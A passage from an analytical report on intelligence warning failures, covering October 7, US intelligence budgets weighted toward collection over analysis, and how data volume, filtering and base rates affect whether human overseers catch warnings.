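| Israeli military, February 2025 | Officers believed Hamas did not want a war and explained away the signs; there was no negligence that night, but a rigid mindset | Ynetnews; Zitun |
| Shin Bet, March 2025 | The agency held the plan twice and never treated it as a realistic threat; it had few spies in Gaza | WFIU and WTIU |
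| Turgeman panel, November 2025 | The military had enough good intelligence to justify an alert, but did not engage with Jericho Wall | Israel National News |

The first and last of these seem to conflict. One of the military's investigations said that nobody, "not even at the lowest intelligence level," had detected any sign of the event in advance. Turgeman's panel wrote that the surprise did not come from a lack of information, "quite the opposite," as quoted by JNS. The military's statement may be true of the attack's date and scale, but it is hard to reconcile with V.'s email if it also describes what analysts knew about Hamas's preparations.

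Yossi Sariel, the departing commander of Unit 8200, criticized the military's investigation in front of 600 commanders. Yehoshua reports in *October 7 was not an accident* that Sariel admitted his own failure but said investigators had not examined how "a disease that spread through the military" had taken hold. He also complained that the lower ranks were getting the blame. According to Sariel, Sinwar had said that tanks at the border and drones in the air would deter him, so deploying both the night before the attack would have made Hamas call off nearly all of it.

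Sariel had a stake in this argument because it shifts attention from what his unit missed to what commanders did with its reports. The military had found that Unit 8200 chose not to track lower-ranking Hamas commanders and fighters, and that it was "deaf and blind" as hundreds of them learned of the plan on October 6. Nobody can be sure that Hamas would have turned back, but moving some tanks would have taken little effort, and commanders could have judged the precaution worthwhile even if they thought an invasion unlikely.

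No independent body has examined the political leaders' role. *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7* (Yonatan, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has repeatedly called for an investigation but has not set one up, and that the dispute over who would appoint its members was unresolved in October 2026.

### The email that nobody opened

One report about October 7 does describe intelligence that went unread. Israel's Channel 12 reported that on October 6 Unit 8200 learned that Hamas had activated part of an important weapon system in northern Gaza and was emptying storehouses. The unit emailed the warning instead of telephoning. It was the eve of a holiday, and nobody in the Gaza Division opened the inbox, according to Israel National News. JNS's *IDF unit sent dramatic warning before Oct. 7* adds that a similar warning six weeks earlier had put the whole sector on high alert.

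Both articles rely on Channel 12, so they count as one source. The military replied that it had investigated extensively and was applying the lessons, but neither confirmed nor denied the story. The five signs in accounts of the military's own investigation include rocket and anti-tank movements, but not an unopened email. The story is plausible, but one unconfirmed report is weak evidence for it.

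If the story is true, the urgent email went unread because email was a poor choice of channel on a holiday evening, not because staff had too much to read. Opening it might not have helped. Channel 12 reported that the division's intelligence officer had seen other signs of weapons activity that week and attributed them to stocktaking and a propaganda video.

### Technology in place of analysts and informants

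Numa has blamed the failure partly on the use of technology in place of professional knowledge of Arabic and Palestinian culture. Milshtein (2026) makes a similar criticism in *50 years and one day*, and a former Unit 8200 official told reporters that the unit had drifted from analysis toward building technology.

The best evidence comes from Unit 8200's own classified review, which Wagner describes from a journalist's account. The unit had introduced a system that pooled intelligence for analysts to search, and its staff stopped pressing their assessments on senior officers. Analysts now had to know what to look for, and many lacked expertise in the subject. One junior analyst missed important signals of unusual activity because he did not know the directorate's term for data about who is communicating with whom. The FBI had similar trouble with its case system in 2001, and larger databases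 would tend to make the problem worse.

The Shin Bet's network of informants had been weak since 2018, when Hamas uncovered a botched Israeli operation in Gaza. An informant close to Sinwar might have supplied the date of the attack, which the intercepts did not reveal. Channel 12 reported that one source passed on accurate information about the plan, including the date, two months beforehand. The Shin Bet, which had only recently recruited the source, judged the information "not meaningful."

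This explanation accounts well for warnings that traveled slowly or not at all, but less well for the rejection of V.'s warning. A technical unit had collected her evidence, she had analyzed it correctly, and the officer who needed her warning had received it. Israel had also moved intelligence resources from Gaza to Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank, so in some respects it was collecting too little.

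### The belief that Hamas was deterred

The military's investigators found a settled view that Hamas neither wanted nor was preparing for a large war, and that Military Intelligence "knew everything" and would have warning. Southern Command's worst-case scenario was about 70 attackers crossing at two points. *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack* (Sasipornkarn, 2025) reports that military planners expected a ground invasion through at most eight points, but Hamas used more than 60 routes. The producers of *Fauda*, an Israeli television thriller, had also rejected as implausible a script in which Hamas stormed the Gaza fence.

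This explanation fits the treatment of V. best of the three. Her readers had the plan and her account of the training, and they interpreted both to fit what they already thought Hamas wanted, much as American officials did in 1941, according to Roberta Wohlstetter. It also explains why officers looked for a harmless meaning in each sign on the last night. It does not explain why no one had shown Jericho Wall to Halevi, who had never heard of it.

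The belief also suited the government, which had let Qatar send money to Gaza to keep it calm. Jones and Pinfold argue that the agencies deferred to assumptions set by the prime minister's office. Three months before the attack, Netanyahu had told the military to concentrate on Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank. In early 2024, Wagner suspected that whoever leaked the first revelations had chosen them to keep attention on the military, so accounts that blame only intelligence officers call for caution.

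However, some evidence supported the belief. In the two years before the attack, Hamas had responded timidly when Israel fought Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group in Gaza.

### Deception by Hamas

Documents that Israeli troops captured in Gaza suggest that some of this restraint was deliberate. *In Hindsight, You Understand How Crazy That Moment Was* (Bergman and Robovitz, 2026) quotes the minutes of a secret Hamas military council that met on January 8, 2023. Its members agreed to put off "the small confrontations," such as rocket fire, until what they called the big project. According to the investigation, the deception plan dated back to 2016 and included deliberately noisy exercises, which Israelis took for showing off. Walla's *Hamas's Deception Plan* (2026) reports on a study of other captured documents, which describe efforts to convince Israel that Hamas was deterred and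 preferred economic arrangements.

Hamas may also have controlled some of Israel's informants. The Jerusalem Post's *Hamas used double agents, deception to fool Israel* describes a study by Jonathan Dahoah Halevi, a retired Israeli officer. The study draws on the testimony of a senior figure in Hamas's military wing, who said that the group discovered an Israeli spy network in 2017, turned some of its members, and had them report until the evening of October 6 that all was normal. The Shin Bet's investigation confirms that its human sources reported routine activity, but does not show that they were double agents. If they were, relying more on informants would have made the surprise worse.

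Bergman and Robovitz count 100 SIM cards that became active at Yom Kippur in 2022 and treat them as part of Hamas's deception. But Zitun reports that Hamas first meant to attack during the High Holidays that year and postponed the attack to better prepare its elite forces. The activations may therefore have been a trick or preparation for the postponed attack. Either way, because no attack followed, Israeli agents discounted the same sign a year later.

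Both sides have reasons to play up the deception. It makes Israeli officers look less careless, and Hamas leaders such as Khaled Mashal have since boasted of it. The noisy exercises deceived only people who already thought Hamas was posturing. V. watched the same exercises and drew the right conclusion, so the deception probably did more to strengthen the Israeli belief than to create it.

The council's minutes would have been far harder to explain away than an exercise, because they recorded private discussions among Hamas's leaders. Military Intelligence did not have them before the attack, and soldiers found some of them during the fighting in Gaza.

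## Why budgets favor collection over analysis

Critics of Israel's Unit 8200 thought it had drifted from analyzing intelligence toward building technology. Since at least 1971, reviewers of the American agencies have made a similar complaint about spending, arguing that the agencies keep buying more collection and leave too little money for analysts.

### The complaint since 1971

In December 1970 President Nixon asked for a study of the intelligence agencies. James Schlesinger, an official in the White House budget office, completed it the following March. A CIA retrospective, *A Look Back … The Landmark Schlesinger Report, 1971*, calls it the first study of how "technical collection," such as by satellite, was affecting the agencies. Schlesinger's study, *A Review of the Intelligence Community* (Office of Management and Budget, 1971), described two "disturbing phenomena": the agencies had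 become much larger and more expensive, and their reports had not improved to match.

Schlesinger credited satellite photographs with greatly improving American knowledge of other countries' military forces. But other kinds of collection had also expanded, without a similar gain in understanding of foreign governments' intentions. The agencies had tended to overlook unpleasant possibilities, such as a Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. Schlesinger thought raw intelligence had become "a proxy for improved analysis, inference, and estimation."

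The CIA disputed his account of costs. According to the CIA's *Intelligence Community Management in the Face of Cost Growth*, one official presented examples meant to "destroy the myth" in the review. Censors removed the dollar figures from the public versions of both documents, so outsiders cannot tell who was right.

In November 1971 Nixon gave the director of central intelligence, who also ran the CIA, formal responsibility for reviewing the intelligence agencies' budgets. The Senate's Church Committee, which investigated the agencies in 1975 and 1976, found that the cost and value of technical collection had caused major bureaucratic conflicts in the 1960s. It also found that senior officials in that decade did not consistently use the CIA's analysis, which may help explain why analysis had few defenders when agencies competed for money.

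In 1996, the House Intelligence Committee's staff study *IC21* found that collection had been taking a larger share of intelligence spending since 1992, because it received smaller cuts as the total fell. Congress had also asked the Aspin-Brown commission whether spending on collection and analysis was seriously out of line with the country's needs. In *The Cost of Intelligence* (1996), the commission said it had looked for a standard for judging this and found none. Most defense secretaries had started from the previous year's figure and adjusted it.

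The Congressional Research Service listed the imbalance as a major concern in March 2001, "with collected data much exceeding analytical capabilities" (2001), and used the same words in August 2003 (2003). The repetition may mean that the imbalance had not improved, or only that the agency had not updated its text.

### What the money buys

The best public figures come from a fiscal year 2013 budget summary that Edward Snowden gave to The Washington Post. The categories below follow Dark Reading's *U.S. Spy Agencies Spend $37 Billion on Data* (2013), and the last amount comes from the Pew Research Center.

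| Category | What it pays for | Amount | Share of $52.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Satellites, electronic surveillance, human sources | $25.3 billion | 48 percent |
| Processing | Filtering, decoding, translating, preparing images, storing and retrieving data | $6.1 billion | 12 percent |
| Analysis | Comparing information from different sources and writing reports for officials | $6.2 billion | 12 percent |
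| Management, facilities and support | Running the agencies | More than $14 billion | More than a quarter |

Agencies therefore planned to spend about four times as much on collection as on analysis. The CIA budgeted $660 million of its $14.7 billion for analysis. The NSA budgeted $650 million of its $10.8 billion for analysis, and more than twice as much for its general computer systems.

Budgets do not always separate collection from processing. The National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and operates spy satellites, budgeted a combined $2.12 billion for gathering and processing satellite images. In 1996, House staff found that processing on the ground could account for two thirds of a space system's cost. Some of what looks like spending on satellites may therefore pay for making their data usable.

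For fiscal 2026 the government requested $81.9 billion for the same national program and another $33.6 billion for military intelligence. It publishes only these totals, so nobody outside the government can tell whether collection's share has changed since 2013.

### Why collection wins the money

Large collection systems have the backing of the companies that build them. In 1996 the National Reconnaissance Office had the highest funding of any intelligence program but almost no federal employees, because contractors did most of the work. The House staff wanted an outside review of the office's policy of supporting its suppliers. Members of Congress have a reason to protect satellite contracts that bring jobs to their districts, but few districts depend on analysts in the same way.

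This explanation is plausible, but the official reviews contain little direct evidence that congressional sponsors kept unnecessary satellites funded. In 1996 the House committee was pressing for smaller, cheaper satellites, while the satellite office preferred large ones. The staff did observe that Congress often examined requests for a few million dollars much more closely than programs whose rounding errors exceeded that amount. A request for another team of analysts would be one of those small requests.

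Staff are also easier to cut than satellites, because an agency can lose some of its analysts but can't launch part of a satellite. In 1991 Congress and the first Bush administration agreed to reduce intelligence personnel by 17.5 percent over six years, and the agencies made most of the cuts by not replacing people who left. The relative ease of cutting staff probably helps explain why collection's share rose while budgets were falling.

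Something similar may be happening now. In 2025 the Trump administration told Congress that it planned to cut about 1,200 CIA positions over several years. That August, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that her office would shrink by more than 40 percent. Neither cut was limited to analysts, but Gabbard's office coordinates other agencies' work and runs no satellites or informants, so its cuts fell on coordination, analysis and administration.

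Collection also has the advantage that managers can count it. They can tell Congress how many images a satellite took, whereas an analyst's good judgment may not be apparent for years. Schlesinger wrote that even if anyone knew how to measure the benefits of intelligence, it would be hard to trace them to particular changes in programs. Critics quoted by the House staff complained that program managers wrote their own "report card." It was hard for the central budget staff to object, since many were on loan from the agencies and would have to go back to them.

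Gaps in collection are also easier to see than gaps in analysis. If the president asks about a missile site and the CIA has no photographs of it, everyone knows what is missing. If the agency has an important recording that nobody has listened to, nobody knows to ask about it. Schlesinger found that agencies routinely turned criticism of their analysis into requests for more collection, and seldom asked whether a small reduction in uncertainty was worth the cost.

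As early as 1996, the House staff warned that the military was paying for prototype drones without providing enough money to process and distribute what the drones collected. Twenty years later, Frank Kendall learned only by asking in Baghdad that nobody was analyzing the video from small drones. In Michigan Public's *Why America's Spies Struggle To Keep Up*, the historian Matthew Aid says the NSA spent billions of dollars on collection systems and computers without building enough power stations to run them. At one point, he says, plugging in a coffee pot could cut off the electricity to a whole wing of the agency's headquarters.

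Officials who request intelligence do not pay for it. Officials told the Aspin-Brown commission that they would make fewer requests if the cost came out of their own departments' budgets. Schlesinger had described how free intelligence encouraged indiscriminate collection. Officials often failed to say what they needed, so analysts asked for a bit of everything, and collectors then concentrated on quantity. He found that analysts were "swamped with data" and had more requests than they could meet.

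After an attack, officials can often add a source faster than they can change how people read existing ones. President Bush authorized the bulk collection of phone records within weeks of September 11. But nearly three years after the Fort Hood shooting, the FBI had not finished its rules for reviewing very large collections. Such rules require offices to agree on who is responsible for what, and may take authority away from some of them.

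Governments sometimes try to improve analysis first. Schlesinger noted that the National Security Act of 1947, which created the CIA, was mainly a response to the confusion before Pearl Harbor. Its drafters wanted one organization to see all the intelligence and report its conclusions to the country's leaders. They did not foresee how expensive collection would become, and they gave nobody clear authority to plan it. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center also received many more people almost immediately after September 11.

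More money did not eliminate gaps in intelligence. *Washington's $52.6B 'Black Budget' exposed* (2013), West Hawaii Today's reprint of The Washington Post's account of the 2013 budget, described an intelligence-gathering "colossus" that still could not give the president critical information about a range of threats.

### Temporary money before September 11

The Joint Inquiry into the September 11 attacks found that the agencies relied on supplemental appropriations for counterterrorism, which are extra funds that Congress approves outside the regular annual budget. The agencies' overall budget peaked in fiscal 1992 and then fell or stayed level after inflation, although counterterrorism spending at least doubled at most agencies. The supplemental money was temporary and not meant for permanent staff. It could pay for equipment or an operation, but a new analyst needs a salary every year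 and may take several years to learn the subject. The agencies also had no separate budget line for counterterrorism, which made it harder to track spending or plan ahead.

CIA Director George Tenet testified that he had told everyone who would listen that he was short "$900 million to $1 billion every year." Agency heads usually want more money, and lack of money was only part of the problem. In December 1998 Tenet had written that the CIA was at war with bin Laden and that he wanted no people or resources spared, but the Counterterrorist Center received no large transfer of staff until after September 11. Yet in early 1999, when the center had three full-time analysts on al-Qaeda, the agencies moved more than 800 analysts to support NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia.

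The Yugoslav case suggests that the agencies could find analysts quickly when senior officials treated a subject as urgent. Moving people permanently to counterterrorism was harder because nobody had lowered the priority of the agencies' other work. The director of central intelligence also had little power to force the agencies to move them. Former Senator Warren Rudman told the Joint Inquiry that the Defense Department controlled 85 percent of the intelligence budget.

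In 2000, NSA director Michael Hayden met resistance even when he tried to move money within his own agency. He wanted to improve its ability to intercept modern communications, but other agencies depended on its existing signals intelligence and did not want to lose it. The competition was between old and new collection, so shifting money from collectors to analysts would not have solved Hayden's problem.

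### Whether the split is wrong

A satellite costs far more than a room full of analysts, so even a perfectly balanced budget would probably give more to collection. Spending four times as much on collection as on analysis therefore does not show that the agencies spend too much on collection. The CIA's *American Intelligence* points out that learning about closed societies required large, complex and expensive systems. Analysts could not have counted Soviet missiles just by studying old reports more closely.

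In the 1990s, the Intelligence Capabilities Task Force, whose dissenting view the House staff cited, found collection and analysis fairly well matched and thought collection might need slightly more emphasis. Others told the staff that more data, rather than more analysis, usually settles arguments over intelligence assessments. The American success at Midway, which depended on newly readable Japanese messages, supports their view.

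A better test is whether the next million dollars would do more good spent on analysts or on a sensor. When an agency's analysts are overloaded, a new sensor helps only if its data is more useful than whatever they stop reading to make time for it. Another analyst may add very little if the existing ones have time to spare but no information about an important question.

An agency could estimate the value of more analysts by examining a random sample of its unreviewed material. For the FBI's 2005 backlog of about 708,000 hours of audio, a sample of 1,000 hours would take one linguist a year. Two important conversations in the sample would suggest about 1,400 in the whole backlog. Finding none would not rule out a large number. If important conversations were scattered randomly at a rate of three per 1,000 hours, or about 2,100 in the backlog, the sample would still miss them all about 5 percent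 of the time. To estimate a sensor's value, the agency could withhold its data from some analysts for a few months and see whether their reports got worse.

None of the reviews from Schlesinger's to the Aspin-Brown commission's made a comparison like this. The House staff recommended setting percentage goals for collection, processing, analysis, communications and support. These would make the split easier to see, but someone would still have to choose the right percentages. The staff also suggested giving vouchers to the users of intelligence, to spend on the collection systems they found most useful. This might have exposed unpopular systems, but users could not have spent the vouchers on analysts. The Aspin-Brown commission rejected the related idea of charging departments for intelligence, partly because an agency might discover something vital to a department that had used up its allowance.

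The strongest evidence of misallocation is that agencies bought collection systems without paying for what was needed to use them. The House staff found that the government routinely spent billions of dollars on satellites and then used them inefficiently for long periods because the processing systems on the ground were late or inadequate. That is wasteful whatever the ideal ratio of collection to analysis spending. Some unused capacity is sensible, though, because agencies build in extra for emergencies.

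Not every surprise attack is evidence for hiring more analysts. More codebreakers might have helped the US Navy before Pearl Harbor, but suitable recruits were hard to find, so money alone might not have been enough. Before October 7, Israel had an analyst who understood Hamas's preparations but no trusted source who could tell it the date.

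## When more data makes an overseer see less

Buying sensors or hiring analysts helps only if it fixes the step at which warnings fail. The table below sorts seven events by the five ways to fail listed at the start. Six were attacks or attempted attacks. The seventh was the American strike in Uruzgan, where the signal was that children were with the vehicles. The table omits the phone records program because its reviewers studied what it produced rather than a particular missed warning.

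| Event | Not collected | Collected but unread | Read but not connected | Understood but not passed on | Received but not acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor | Any message naming the target | Naval messages about torpedo practice | Clues spread across several offices | Decrypted telegrams withheld from Hawaii | War warning; submarine report |
| September 11 | Time, place and method | A third of the FBI's Arabic material | Phoenix memo and Moussaoui's arrest | Two hijackers' travel, which the CIA kept from the FBI | President's brief of August 6 |
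| Fort Hood | Any sign of the attack itself | None | Hasan's later messages | San Diego's doubts about the assessment | Lead closed without an interview |
| Flight 253 | None known | Possibly a report on an associate of Aulaqi | Father's warning and the link to Aulaqi | CIA's draft report | Embassy's cable; visa left valid |
| Boston | What Tsarnaev's former girlfriend knew | Airport alert in January 2012 | Watchlist record with a misspelled name | Possibly word of his trip | Russian warning, in a closed case |
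| Uruzgan | None | None | None | Screeners' certainty about the children | Report of "possible children" |
| October 7 | The date, from a trusted source | One email, if Channel 12 is right | Five signs on the last night | Attack plan, which the chief of staff never saw | Sergeant V.'s warnings |

Every row has an entry in the last column, so part of the warning always reached someone who could have acted on it. Unread material was a less consistent factor. Two of its five entries are doubtful, and Pearl Harbor is the only case where the unread evidence was clearly better than what officials had read.

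The amount of data also varied widely. The two FBI readers in San Diego had 65 to 70 documents a day, while the Predator crew over Uruzgan had a handful of messages about children and read them aloud. Overseers can therefore fail even when they have very little data. Whether adding data can make them do worse is a separate question.

### When extra information cannot hurt

The statistician David Blackwell answered part of this question in the early 1950s, in work on comparing experiments. Suppose a decision-maker has some data, x, and has worked out the best action to take for each thing x might show. If she then gets more data, y, she can still ignore it and follow her old plan. The expected payoff from her best plan using both, V(x, y), is therefore never less than the expected payoff from her best plan using x alone, V(x).

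Blackwell's full theorem is stronger. It shows that one source is at least as useful as another to every decision-maker, whatever their goals and prior beliefs, if and only if anyone could imitate the second source by adding random noise to the first.

The argument assumes that the overseer draws correct conclusions from the data, and that reading or ignoring it takes her no effort. If she has a fixed false belief, new reports may strengthen it, but a few reports can do that as well as many. Volume by itself does harm only if two further conditions hold: her readers cannot review everything that arrives, and they sort it imperfectly. Otherwise, they would either read everything or skip only noise.

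Officials also risk blame if they discard a report that later proves true, which may help explain why American agencies nominated so many people for the watchlist after the attempted bombing of Flight 253. An enemy can exploit this caution. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) cites a report in The Economist that some security officials suspected al-Qaeda of flooding Britain with plots to overwhelm its defenses.

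### A worked example

Suppose an agency's readers can examine 1,000 items a day and recognize 75 percent of the signals they read. A software filter flags 90 percent of signals and 5 percent of other items, and the readers examine only the flagged items, in no particular order. The results below are daily averages.

At first the agency collects 10,000 items a day, of which 10 are signals. The filter flags 9 of the signals and about 500 noise items. The readers get through all 509 flagged items and recognize three quarters of the 9 signals, or about 6.8.

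The agency then adds new sources, and the daily total rises to 100,000 items with 12 signals. The filter flags 10.8 signals and about 5,000 noise items. The readers can examine only a fifth of the flagged items, so they see about 2.2 signals and recognize 1.6. The agency collects two more signals a day than before but finds about five fewer.

| Situation | Items flagged | Share read | Signals found |
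|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 items, 10 signals, 5 percent false alarms | 509 | All | 6.8 |
| 100,000 items, 12 signals, 5 percent false alarms | 5,010 | 20 percent | 1.6 |
| 100,000 items, 12 signals, 1 percent false alarms | 1,011 | 99 percent | 8.0 |
| 100,000 items, 12 signals, 5 percent false alarms, old sources first | 5,010 | All of the old, 11 percent of the new | 6.9 |

A better filter can reverse the loss. If the false alarm rate falls to 1 percent and nothing else changes, the readers find 8.0 signals. The new sources reduce the number found only if the rate is above about 1.2 percent. Keeping the old filter and hiring more readers would be much more expensive, because the agency would need enough of them to read about 4,200 items a day, more than four times as many as it has, just to get back to 6.8 signals.

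A stricter filter usually loses hits too. Filters typically score each item and flag those above a threshold. Raising the threshold removes noise, but it also removes signals that look weak, such as a call about a wedding. If cutting false alarms to 1 percent also pushed the hit rate below about 76 percent, the readers would again find fewer signals than they did before the new sources arrived.

The readers could also keep the old filter and finish the old sources before starting on the new ones. They would then find 6.9 signals, slightly more than at the beginning, so the harm comes from being unable to rank the items. About one in 57 flagged items from the old sources is a signal, compared with one in 2,500 from the new ones. Readers who know this can treat the new material as optional, much as Blackwell's decision-maker does.

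Ranking by source is risky because the most important signal may be in the new material. If the readers started with the old sources, they would find any given new signal only about 7 percent of the time. The US Navy's codebreakers made a similar choice in 1941, working on readable diplomatic telegrams and leaving the naval messages for later. Reading everything in random order would make up for the old signals lost only if each new signal were worth about 44 old ones.

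The example may overstate the loss because it treats signals as separate. One recognized signal can lead to others if the reader searches for the sender's name. The San Diego readers noticed Nidal Hasan's first message, and a search could have brought up the rest. In another respect, the example understates the loss, because it assumes that overloaded readers stay as accurate as rested ones.

### Searching a whole population for terrorists

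The arithmetic is much worse when an agency searches the records of a whole country for a few unknown terrorists. Jeff Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, described this problem after September 11. Their 2006 paper, *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, opposed using statistical patterns to pick out likely terrorists among people nobody suspected.

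A medical test illustrates the problem. Suppose one American in a thousand has a disease, and a test detects it in 99 percent of the people who have it and wrongly reports it in 1 percent of those who don't. In a population of 300 million, the test finds 297,000 patients, but nearly three million healthy people also test positive and have an unnecessary biopsy. Only about 9 percent of the people who test positive are ill.

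Terrorists are far rarer than that. Jonas and Harper cite law professor Jeffrey Rosen's hypothetical example of a system with 99 percent accuracy searching for the 19 hijackers. It would flag about three million suspects, or roughly 160,000 for each hijacker. The FBI officer who assessed Hasan spent four hours on him. At that rate, checking three million people would take about 6,000 person-years.

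Jonas and Harper also doubt that anyone could build a system with 99 percent accuracy. Retailers train their software on millions of purchases, yet most people who receive the resulting advertisements do not respond. Major terrorist attacks come every few years, and each is different, so software for predicting them has few examples to learn from. Flagging anything unusual would be no better, since terrorists could avoid notice by behaving normally.

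Jonas and Harper's one real example is less one-sided than they suggest. After September 11, Hank Asher, who owned a data company, searched its records for people with traits he thought might indicate ties to terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. His final list of 1,200 names included five of the hijackers. Jonas and Harper give the false positive rate as above 99 percent, meaning that more than 99 percent of the people on the list were not hijackers. As this report uses the terms, the false alarm rate was only about 0.0004 percent of the population, and the hit rate was 26 percent of the hijackers.

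A list of 1,200 people that included five of the hijackers would have been extremely useful in August 2001, because investigators could have checked everyone on it. But Asher made the list after the attack, when the hijackers' backgrounds and methods were known, so it is weak evidence that he could have made one as good beforehand.

Jonas and Harper propose that investigators start from known suspects and follow their connections. The hijacker Nawaf al-Hazmi was listed in the San Diego telephone directory. He booked his ticket with the same address and credit card as Salem al-Hazmi, and another hijacker, Ahmed al-Nami, applied for a Florida identity card with an address Nawaf had used. Starting from a suspect raises the base rate, because a person who shares a credit card with an al-Qaeda member is far more likely to be involved than a person chosen at random. Jonas and Harper admit that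 this is easy to say in hindsight, and that finding all 19 hijackers would have been a lot to expect.

Taipale (2007) replied directly in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Kim Taipale, who ran a technology policy center, agreed that a single search for something extremely rare will mostly flag innocent people. In his example, a 99.9 percent accurate test for 3,000 terrorists among 300 million people wrongly flags about 300,000. But he argued that real systems work in stages. An inexpensive first search narrows the population, a more accurate test examines whoever is left, and links from confirmed suspects help find people the first search missed.

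If the second test in Taipale's example were also 99.9 percent accurate, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, only about 300 innocent people would remain alongside nearly all the terrorists. But it is hard to keep the mistakes unrelated. If one program flags an innocent student because of his travel and bank transfers, a second program that uses the same records will probably flag him too. The second test needs different evidence, such as an interview, which uses up review capacity.

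Taipale also thought software could learn from more common activities that precede attacks, such as identity theft and buying weapons. He questioned the distinction between following leads and searching for patterns, because software may have to screen every shared frequent flyer account to find the one that a suspect shares. He acknowledged that his proposals needed more research in working systems. In written answers after the same hearing, Jim Harper (2007) said secrecy made it hard to tell which government programs used data mining, let alone whether it worked.

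Later assessments disagreed in similar ways. A National Research Council committee concluded that automated identification of terrorists was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal." Tunkelang, in *NRC Report*, responded that every such technique produces false positives, and that what matters is whether it does better than the alternatives. Chatham House (2019) argued that predictive methods that accurately direct attention to likely threats could reduce the number of people under invasive monitoring.

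The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Taipale quotes a blog post in which Jonas himself called data mining "quite useful" for deciding which of several hundred thousand people with expired visas to investigate first. An agency that already has a list of suspects must decide whom to check first, and even a weak pattern can improve on a random order. Creating that list from 300 million people requires a far more accurate pattern. The base-rate argument succeeds against this second use, at least until someone demonstrates such accuracy on future attacks.

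### Betts on why failures are inevitable

Richard Betts did not expect better sorting to remove the problem. His *Analysis, War, and Decision* names three obstacles to accurate warning, one of which is ambiguous evidence. Trujillo's *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?* (2012), which applies Betts's theory to September 11, explains that evidence can be ambiguous because it is scarce, contradictory or too plentiful. Analysts and leaders then rely on instinct. Betts's theory thus allows for overload as one of several sources of uncertainty.

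Another obstacle is what he calls ambivalence of judgment. Analysts who face uncertain evidence write cautious reports, and a leader can pick out whichever part supports an existing policy. Reforms also take time and money, and agencies let them lapse if officials see no practical benefit.

Betts thought most remedies create new problems. If analysts assume the worst about every threat, all threats start to look equally serious and officials stop responding to them. People may pay less attention to a devil's advocate because they know that arguing against the prevailing view is the job. Competing assessments may make it easier for leaders to find reports that agree with them. Since he believed some failures would remain after any reform, Betts recommended modest improvements and, as Trujillo reports, a tolerance for disaster.

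"Inevitable" here applies to the long run. Suppose an agency faces 20 serious plots and has a 95 percent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. It then has a 64 percent chance of missing at least one. If reforms raise its chance of stopping each plot to 99 percent, the chance of missing at least one falls to 18 percent. Even if Betts is right that failures will always occur, such reforms would be well worth making. His argument also does not excuse a particular mistake, such as leaving two known al-Qaeda suspects off a watchlist for 20 months.

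### Dahl on precise warnings

Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, thinks governments are trying to fix the wrong thing. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), he compares failures with successes and concludes that better analysis and more imagination are not enough. Prevention, he argues, requires precise, tactical-level intelligence and leaders willing to act on it. His main example of a military success is the Battle of Midway, as it was for Ariel Levite. He also uses a 1993 plan to bomb New York landmarks, including the United Nations headquarters. The FBI stopped the attack because it had an informant among the plotters.

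His 2011 study covers 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets from 1987 to October 2010. Police, intelligence or security services stopped 128 of them. The plotters tried and failed in 15 cases and called off the plot in nine, and it is unclear why the other 24 failed.

Of the 89 domestic plots stopped, 66 involved undercover agents, informants or tips from the public. Intercepted communications played a part in 11, and chance encounters with the police in 8. A plot could count in more than one category. Intercepts were somewhat more common overseas, where they played a part in 6 of 39 plots, but human sources still appeared in 14.

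The plot against Fort Dix, an Army base in New Jersey, is typical. In January 2006 several men asked an electronics store to copy a video onto a DVD. A clerk saw them firing weapons on the tape, hesitated overnight and called the police. The FBI put two informants into the group and watched it for 15 months before making arrests. The clerk had noticed something odd and knew whom to tell, so nobody had to find the first signal in a database.

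In the Belfer Center's *Preventing Terrorist Attacks* (2008), Dahl argued that the intelligence needed to stop the next attack had probably not been collected yet, a conclusion many critics of the agencies would reject. CounterPunch's *The Costly Failures of Intelligence* (2024), by contrast, maintains that collection was adequate before Pearl Harbor, September 11 and October 7, and that analysis failed. Dahl wanted more local informants and tips rather than more bulk data. His 2013 commentary for START, a terrorism research consortium, is titled *It's not Big Data, but Little Data, that Prevents Terrorist Attacks*.

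The political scientist James Wirtz criticizes this view. In *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (2024), he revisits two propositions he draws from Betts: accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major failure, and failures are inevitable. In extracts on the blog Talentcel and Narcissism Research, he objects that good signals in the successful cases do not prove that signals were missing from the failures. He also points to July 1990, when Charles Allen, the American intelligence officer responsible for warning, took satellite pictures of the Iraqi buildup near Kuwait to the National Security Council. Iraq invaded about a week later, and the administration had done nothing to prevent it.

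Allen's warning is a problem for the view that precise intelligence is sufficient. Dahl can reply that the leaders were not receptive, which is the other half of his explanation. But this makes his theory hard to test, since after any failure one can say that the warning was too imprecise or that the leaders were not listening. Two reviews of his *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* differ on how he explains Pearl Harbor. One emphasizes both a lack of tactical intelligence and poor reception, while the other gives unreceptive commanders as the main difference from Midway.

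To make the theory testable, someone would have to rate the precision of each warning without knowing how leaders responded to it. October 7 would be an informative case. V. described the method of attack and the forces that would carry it out, but gave no date. An evaluator would have to decide whether her warning was precise enough before learning that her superiors had called it imaginary.

One reviewer suggests that how precise a warning must be depends on who receives it. Military commanders are used to moving forces on incomplete evidence, whereas law enforcement officials need a case that will stand up in court and may set ambiguous information aside. This fits the FBI's treatment of the Phoenix memo in 2001, but it fits Israel less well, because the officers who wanted more certainty on the night of October 6 were soldiers.

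### Hindsight and missing successes

Judging precision is difficult because investigators usually know the outcome. After an attack they can search for the attacker's name, which greatly raises the base rate, whereas analysts working before the attack had to consider every name in the files. *Analysis of the FBI's Failure to Stop the Boston Marathon Bombings* (Schneier, 2014) quotes Philip Heymann's warning against forgetting this difference.

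Investigators can partly avoid hindsight bias by asking whether officials followed the rules that existed at the time. In January 2000, the CIA had standing instructions to report suspected terrorists for the watchlist, so its officers should have reported al-Mihdhar even without knowing about September 11. The Japanese messages about torpedoes are harder to judge, because researchers picked the revealing ones from more than 26,000 after they knew the target.

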